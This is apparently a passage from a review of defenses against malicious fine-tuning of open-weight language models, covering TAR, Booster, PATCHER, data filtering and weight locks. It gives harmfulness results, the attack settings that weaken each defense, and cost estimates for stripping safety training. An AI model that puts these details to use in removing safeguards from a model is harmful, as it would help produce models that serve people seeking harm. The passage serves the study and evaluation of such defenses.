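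Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defenses that other researchers had built and released. Of these defenses, TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model got only 18 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions right, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 points of the loss, and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

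The group then built seven defenses itself and applied them to three models. With four of them, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 percent, but harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

Defenses worked better against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2 percent of its data harmful, then tuned the settings of a defense called Booster against it. The tuned defense reduced the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, no setting brought the score below 0.82. Booster might therefore protect against a few harmful examples that get into a company's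 training data by accident, but not against someone who wants a harmful model.

### A defense that holds for longer

The best recent evidence that the protection can last comes from PATCHER, a method from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). PATCHER repeatedly simulates a 300-step attack and trains the model to stay safe afterwards. Earlier methods of this kind simulate much shorter attacks because they need a new simulation for every training step. PATCHER can simulate longer attacks because it reuses each simulation for up to 1,000 training steps.

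In the main test, the attacker trained a model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful answers mixed with 800 math problems. The researchers ran every attack with five seeds. The table shows how often the models then fully complied with harmful requests from the AdvBench set.

| Model | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.7% | 56.4% |

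The advantage persisted when the researchers varied the number of attack steps but shrank when they changed the harmful data. With one other dataset, the smallest model complied with 71.4 percent of requests under PATCHER, compared with 76.1 percent after ordinary safety training. The researchers also report that PATCHER weakened when the attacker used a larger dataset, a moderately higher learning rate or certain other optimizers.

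The measured effect depends on which model judges the answers. In the main results, which were scored by one language model, PATCHER lowered the smallest model's average compliance across three sets of requests from 51 to 21 percent. When four other models judged the same experiment, PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training was only 3 to 6 percentage points. A human check of 650 answers found the main judge reasonably accurate, but the true benefit is uncertain because the judges disagree.

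PATCHER leaves models able to learn from fine-tuning. Its models learned math from the harmless part of the data about as well as other models did, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* describes this preserved plasticity as a strength.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The strongest claim of durability comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who removed dangerous knowledge from the training data instead of from the model. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8 to 9 percent of the total. A less strict version rechecked some of the flagged documents with a small classifier. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training and did not noticeably affect unrelated abilities.

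The attacks consisted of up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing defenses. They also still lacked knowledge of these threats after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, the main comparison method.

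This attack was much longer than the others described here, and O'Brien and colleagues excluded questions that models could answer without reading them. But they used only one learning rate, in two runs that trained all the weights and two that used LoRA. In the test by Rosati and colleagues, a filtered model recovered in 126 steps at a slightly higher learning rate. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one attack trained on scientific papers about the subject and the other on exam questions. Later rescaling experiments by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues suggest that some of the resistance may come from how the weights are stored rather than from missing knowledge.

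Filtering also has a narrower use than a lock. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it can durably keep knowledge of a whole scientific field out of a model, but doesn't give lasting protection for simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.

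### What an attack costs

Few papers give the cost of an attack in money. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that nobody knows how much the need for suitable training data would hinder attackers.

A rough calculation is possible for the attack on the filtered models, which took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. If an attacker makes $n$ attempts, each lasting $h$ hours on $g$ processors that rent for $p$ dollars an hour, the bill is

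$$n \times h \times g \times p$$

O'Brien and colleagues do not give a price, but at an assumed $3 an hour, one attempt would cost about $100 and a search over 40 settings about $4,000. At the same speed per step, a recovery in 126 steps would take about 14 minutes and cost less than $2.

The attack also used only 305 million tokens, about 0.06 percent of the 550 billion used in pretraining. The forum exchange on attack budgets suggested that a state or large group might spend 1 percent of the pretraining cost or more. Even 1 percent would allow training 18 times as long as this attack, far longer than in any test described here.

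### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Hossain and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, neither with an added defense, on 64 harmful examples. Size alone evidently doesn't make a model harder to corrupt. Qwen3-32B had a harmfulness score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its smaller counterpart.

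Each step costs more on a larger model because computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Repeating the 17-hour attack on a model with 70 billion parameters would therefore cost about $1,000 at the same assumed price.

Evidence on defended models of this size is scarce. The largest locked model in a published test is GPT-OSS-20B, to which Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef. Data filtering has a mixed record on larger models. Casper and colleagues cite one attempt on gpt-oss that did not work.

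### Tests of true locks

Neither Zloczower and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues tested SpecDef or DLR-Lock. In their own tests, the developers used several learning rates and attacked an unlocked model for comparison. But most of the SpecDef runs ended in collapse, so they don't show how long recovery takes, and the DLR-Lock developers did not check whether the fine-tuned model would give harmful answers.

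The failures of other defenses do not show that a lock would fail too. A lock is meant to prevent learning, and Vaccine's model could still learn, since it gained 9 points of capability during the attack. The lessons about testing apply more directly to locks. Learning rates, for example, may matter even more for a lock that works through curvature, because such a lock depends on which rates keep training stable.

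Long training budgets also matter because a lock may only slow training. If so, harmfulness should follow the same course as in an unlocked model but over more steps, and stopping a test early would make the defense look successful. This is an inference from how such locks work.

Preventing a model from learning would also not stop people from misusing what it already knows. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds this gap in TAR and SEAM, which are built on the assumption that attackers must add harmful capabilities by fine-tuning.

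None of these evaluations includes a language model in which researchers had deliberately induced the symptoms of accidental plasticity loss, such as dormant units or redundant features. The closest evidence is the Zyphra experiment with Vietnamese, in which the loss was small and accidental.
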